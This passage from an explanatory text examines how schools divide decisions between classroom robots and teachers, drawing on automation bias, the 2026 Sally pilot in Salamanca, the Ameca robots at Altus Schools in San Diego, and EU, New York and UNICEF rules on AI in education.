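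Punishment raises a similar difficulty, because English law gives the power to discipline pupils to teachers and other paid staff in charge of them, and a robot is presumably neither. It is also unclear what a robot could do to a pupil who ignored it. A human assistant may pull two fighting children apart, but few parents would want a machine to try. A robot that keeps order therefore needs a person it can call for help.

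### Four ways to divide the work

A school can give a robot part of a decision and keep the rest. The table applies four arrangements to Mia's whisper.

| Arrangement | What the robot does | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It informs | Tells the teacher that a pupil would like to talk | The teacher | She is busy and forgets |
| It proposes | Suggests comparing two exercise books, and waits for approval | The teacher | She approves without thinking |
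| It acts within limits | Urges Mia to speak up, and reports only danger | Staff, when they set the limits | A case arises that the limits do not fit |
| It acts alone | Chooses among all three options | Nobody at the time | A child suffers before anyone notices the mistake |

Even a robot that only passes on information makes some value-laden choices. It has to select what to report, and a teacher who hears about every noisy boy but never about pupils who cheat quietly will form a distorted picture of her class. In Mia's case, the message that a pupil would like to talk may reveal more than Mia wanted.

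One compromise is to require the teacher's approval so that a person makes the final decision, but she may not have time to check every case. The hypothetical detector described earlier produced 68 suspicions in a 40-minute lesson, most of them false. Checking each for 20 seconds would take her almost 23 minutes. She would very likely stop looking before she approved them, and so approve false accusations.

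Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that usually alerted them to events. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3%. A teacher who relies on a robot to notice bullying might similarly stop watching for it herself.

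The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but here a person protects the system and its maker. A teacher who approved 68 suggestions in a lesson would be in that position if Jon's father complained about one of them.

A school can reduce the risk by having the robot ask for the teacher's approval less often. The robot might choose quiz questions on its own and ask only about decisions that would affect how people treat a particular child, perhaps two or three times a day. The school could also add a few suggestions that it knows to be wrong and check whether teachers reject them. If teachers approve these too, the human check isn't working, and the school should have the robot propose less or give teachers more time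 to review its proposals.

### Sally in Salamanca

Two American schools had to make such choices in 2026. The Salamanca City Central School District has about 1,300 pupils and lies on the Seneca Nation's reservation in western New York. In June its board agreed to buy Sally, the seated humanoid mentioned earlier, and a matching avatar for pupils' laptops. The maker, Realbotix, announced the plan on 24 June. According to MeriTalk SLG, the company expected to expand it from the high school's AI and robotics courses to about 500 pupils in the autumn.

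In *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid Robot Into Classroom*, an article on the plan for the news site New York Focus, Melissa Manno (2026) reports a price of $57,590 for both products together, although Realbotix lists that model of robot alone from $95,000. Pupils would identify themselves to Sally with a code. The robot could then use their learning data and continue the conversation they had with the avatar the day before. Words connected with suicide or self-harm, and other flagged terms, would trigger an alert to the school's administrators.

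The privacy promises do not fit this description well. Salamanca City Central School District's *Preparing Students for Tomorrow While Keeping Learning at the Center* says that the system does not collect personally identifiable information, record audio or video, or transmit data to Realbotix. But a robot cannot resume a pupil's conversation without stored information about that pupil, and an alert about self-harm is of little use unless it identifies the child. *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher* (Marcelo, 2026) reports that Realbotix later told the Associated Press that any information linked to students would be encrypted and under the district's control. This is more believable than the promise to collect no identifiable information.

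Sally's makers had prepared it to respond to at least one kind of disclosure. When the company's chief executive told the avatar that another pupil was bullying him and that he wanted revenge, it expressed sympathy and advised him to tell a trusted adult at school and his parents. Manno (2026), in *I Interviewed Realbotix’s AI Teaching Assistant. Here’s What Happened*, received similar advice when she posed as a bullied student. The advice is sensible and corresponds to urging Mia to tell her teacher, but it leaves the child to act on it. A list of flagged terms might catch a child who mentions suicide, but it could easily miss one who says only that she doesn't want to go home.

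The district publicised the pilot on 10 July, and opposition grew quickly. Some critics objected to the maker, whose parent company also has a stake in a manufacturer of sex dolls. Realbotix said the businesses had separate staff, premises and products. Others objected to the choice of school. Tothemaonline's *Από τις sex dolls... στα θρανία*, a Greek report, quotes a member of the Seneca community who was angry that people were once again experimenting on Indigenous children. The superintendent, Mark Beehler, defended the purchase. He told Marcelo that his pupils usually have to travel an hour or two to see new technology, and that the robot would help "level the playing field". He also said that a robot could not possibly replace a human in a school.

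On 24 July the state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote to him. Manno (2026), in *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny*, reports that Rosa was still concerned about the effect of a humanoid robot on a high school classroom, even though her department had met the district that week. According to Marcelo, Rosa had also noticed that the district's assurance to her that Sally would not deliver instruction contradicted a presentation to its board, which called the robot a "tutoring platform". A school is unlikely to have settled which decisions its robot may make before it has settled whether the robot will teach.

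The district suspended the project within hours. BTPM's *Salamanca schools putting AI project with Realbotix on hold* (2026) quotes the district's statement that it will work on "enhanced student data privacy agreements" with the state and continue to consult the community. Post-Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026) also describes the project as officially on hiatus.

The teachers' unions wanted more than a pause while paperwork was completed. The president of the local association had asked the district to suspend the programme immediately, Tothemaonline reports. Melinda Person, who leads the state union, said that pupils need "real relationships with caring adults", not robots. She also argued that pupils' safeguards should not depend on which district a vendor approaches next or on whether a reporter finds out in time. This second argument would apply even to an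 excellent robot, because it concerns who decides and when.

New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11693* (2026), introduced on 2 September, would take much of the decision away from school districts. It would require every district to adopt a written policy on humanoid robots that bans AI-enabled ones from any "instructional capacity", including leading lessons, tutoring, grading, and other teaching duties that licensed staff ordinarily perform. The Assembly referred the bill to its education committee.

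The bill's title mentions avatars, but its definition covers only physical devices. Sally could not explain fractions, but the avatar could, using the same software on a laptop. The ban also concerns instruction, so it might still allow a robot that keeps children company at break, even though children would be at least as likely to tell their secrets to that robot as to one that teaches.

### Ameca in San Diego

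Altus Schools, a charter school chain in San Diego, bought two Ameca humanoid robots for $500,000. The robots have grey silicone faces and use ChatGPT. Many of the chain's pupils have fallen behind at other schools, and a disproportionate number are poor, homeless or disabled. In June 2026, a Voice of San Diego reporter watched two middle school pupils interview one of the robots while it played the inventor Nikola Tesla. The robot and the children kept interrupting each other, and it spoke so fast that they had to ask it to repeat its introduction three times. Cathryn Rambo, the dean of academic studies, called the lesson "clunky" and said it was the first time she had tried it.

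The robot has four personas: teacher, college and career planner, translator and "wellness coach". Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College London, finds the idea of using a robot for mental health support "frightening beyond all words". Altus says the coach is for things like advice on exam nerves. If a pupil is upset about an argument with a parent, Rambo said, "we're never going to put them in front of a robot."

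That limit is clear, but it works only if staff already know why the pupil is upset. A pupil might first mention the argument during a talk about exam nerves. Altus's rule that staff never leave children alone with the robots is a better safeguard, because an adult can take over. Altus also says that the robots do not record data and that their memory is erased after every interaction. This protects pupils' privacy, but it means the adult has to remember any warning signs.

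The report is most revealing on a smaller matter, which people the robot could imitate. The manufacturer, Engineered Arts, had restricted imitation because it could lead to inappropriate content. Altus asked for a change, and an engineer relaxed the restriction. The robot could then speak as Bill Clinton or the rapper Tupac Shakur, but still not as certain other rappers and criminals. It would discuss Clinton's foreign policy but be more guarded about Monica Lewinsky. A school official and an engineer had decided by email what was fit for children to hear. Johnson's account fits the episode well, since the designer and the user both shaped what the robot would say.

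Altus has set no end date for the pilot. It hopes to see higher test scores eventually but has no hard data on performance yet. When asked for three words to describe the robot, pupils most often choose "creepy", though some drop the word after spending time with it. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, thinks the money would have been better spent on tutors, mentors or healthy snacks. Spending it on a robot was itself a value-laden decision by the school, and her comparison is fair because an adult mentor can also handle what a pupil says in confidence.

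### What the law allows

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems in schools and workplaces that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Software there may detect an obvious smile but may not infer from it that a child is happy. If Mia says "I'm scared", a robot may respond to her words but generally may not infer fear from a tremble in her voice. Gwen, the fictional robot that noticed Sandra speaking in a higher voice, would probably break this law in a Swedish or Portuguese school if it took the higher pitch as a sign of distress.

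The Act classifies other educational systems as high-risk and permits them under strict conditions. High-risk systems include those that evaluate learning outcomes and those that detect prohibited behaviour during tests. A robot that watched for copying in a test would therefore be high-risk, while one that noticed a pupil looking at another's work during pair work might not be. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The article on oversight explicitly mentions automation bias, so approving every decision without checking it would not be the oversight lawmakers intended.

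These conditions were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, as the National Law Review reported that month. The ban on inferring emotions already applies in European schools, but the high-risk duties for robots that mark pupils' work do not yet apply.

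An order from Commissioner Rosa has banned New York schools from buying or using facial recognition since September 2023. For other biometric technology, schools must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. Salamanca's planned robot would not have used facial recognition, so pupils would have identified themselves by telling it a number. A pupil who knew a classmate's number could perhaps have pretended to be that classmate and heard what they had been discussing.

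UNICEF's guidance on AI for children is not binding, but it covers more of Mia's case than either law. Under the 2021 version, which UNICEF has since updated, governments and companies should support children's development, treat them fairly, protect their data, explain systems in ways they can understand, and include them in designing the systems that affect them. In Salamanca, the board bought the robot first, and one parent told Manno that she learned about it from a Facebook post.
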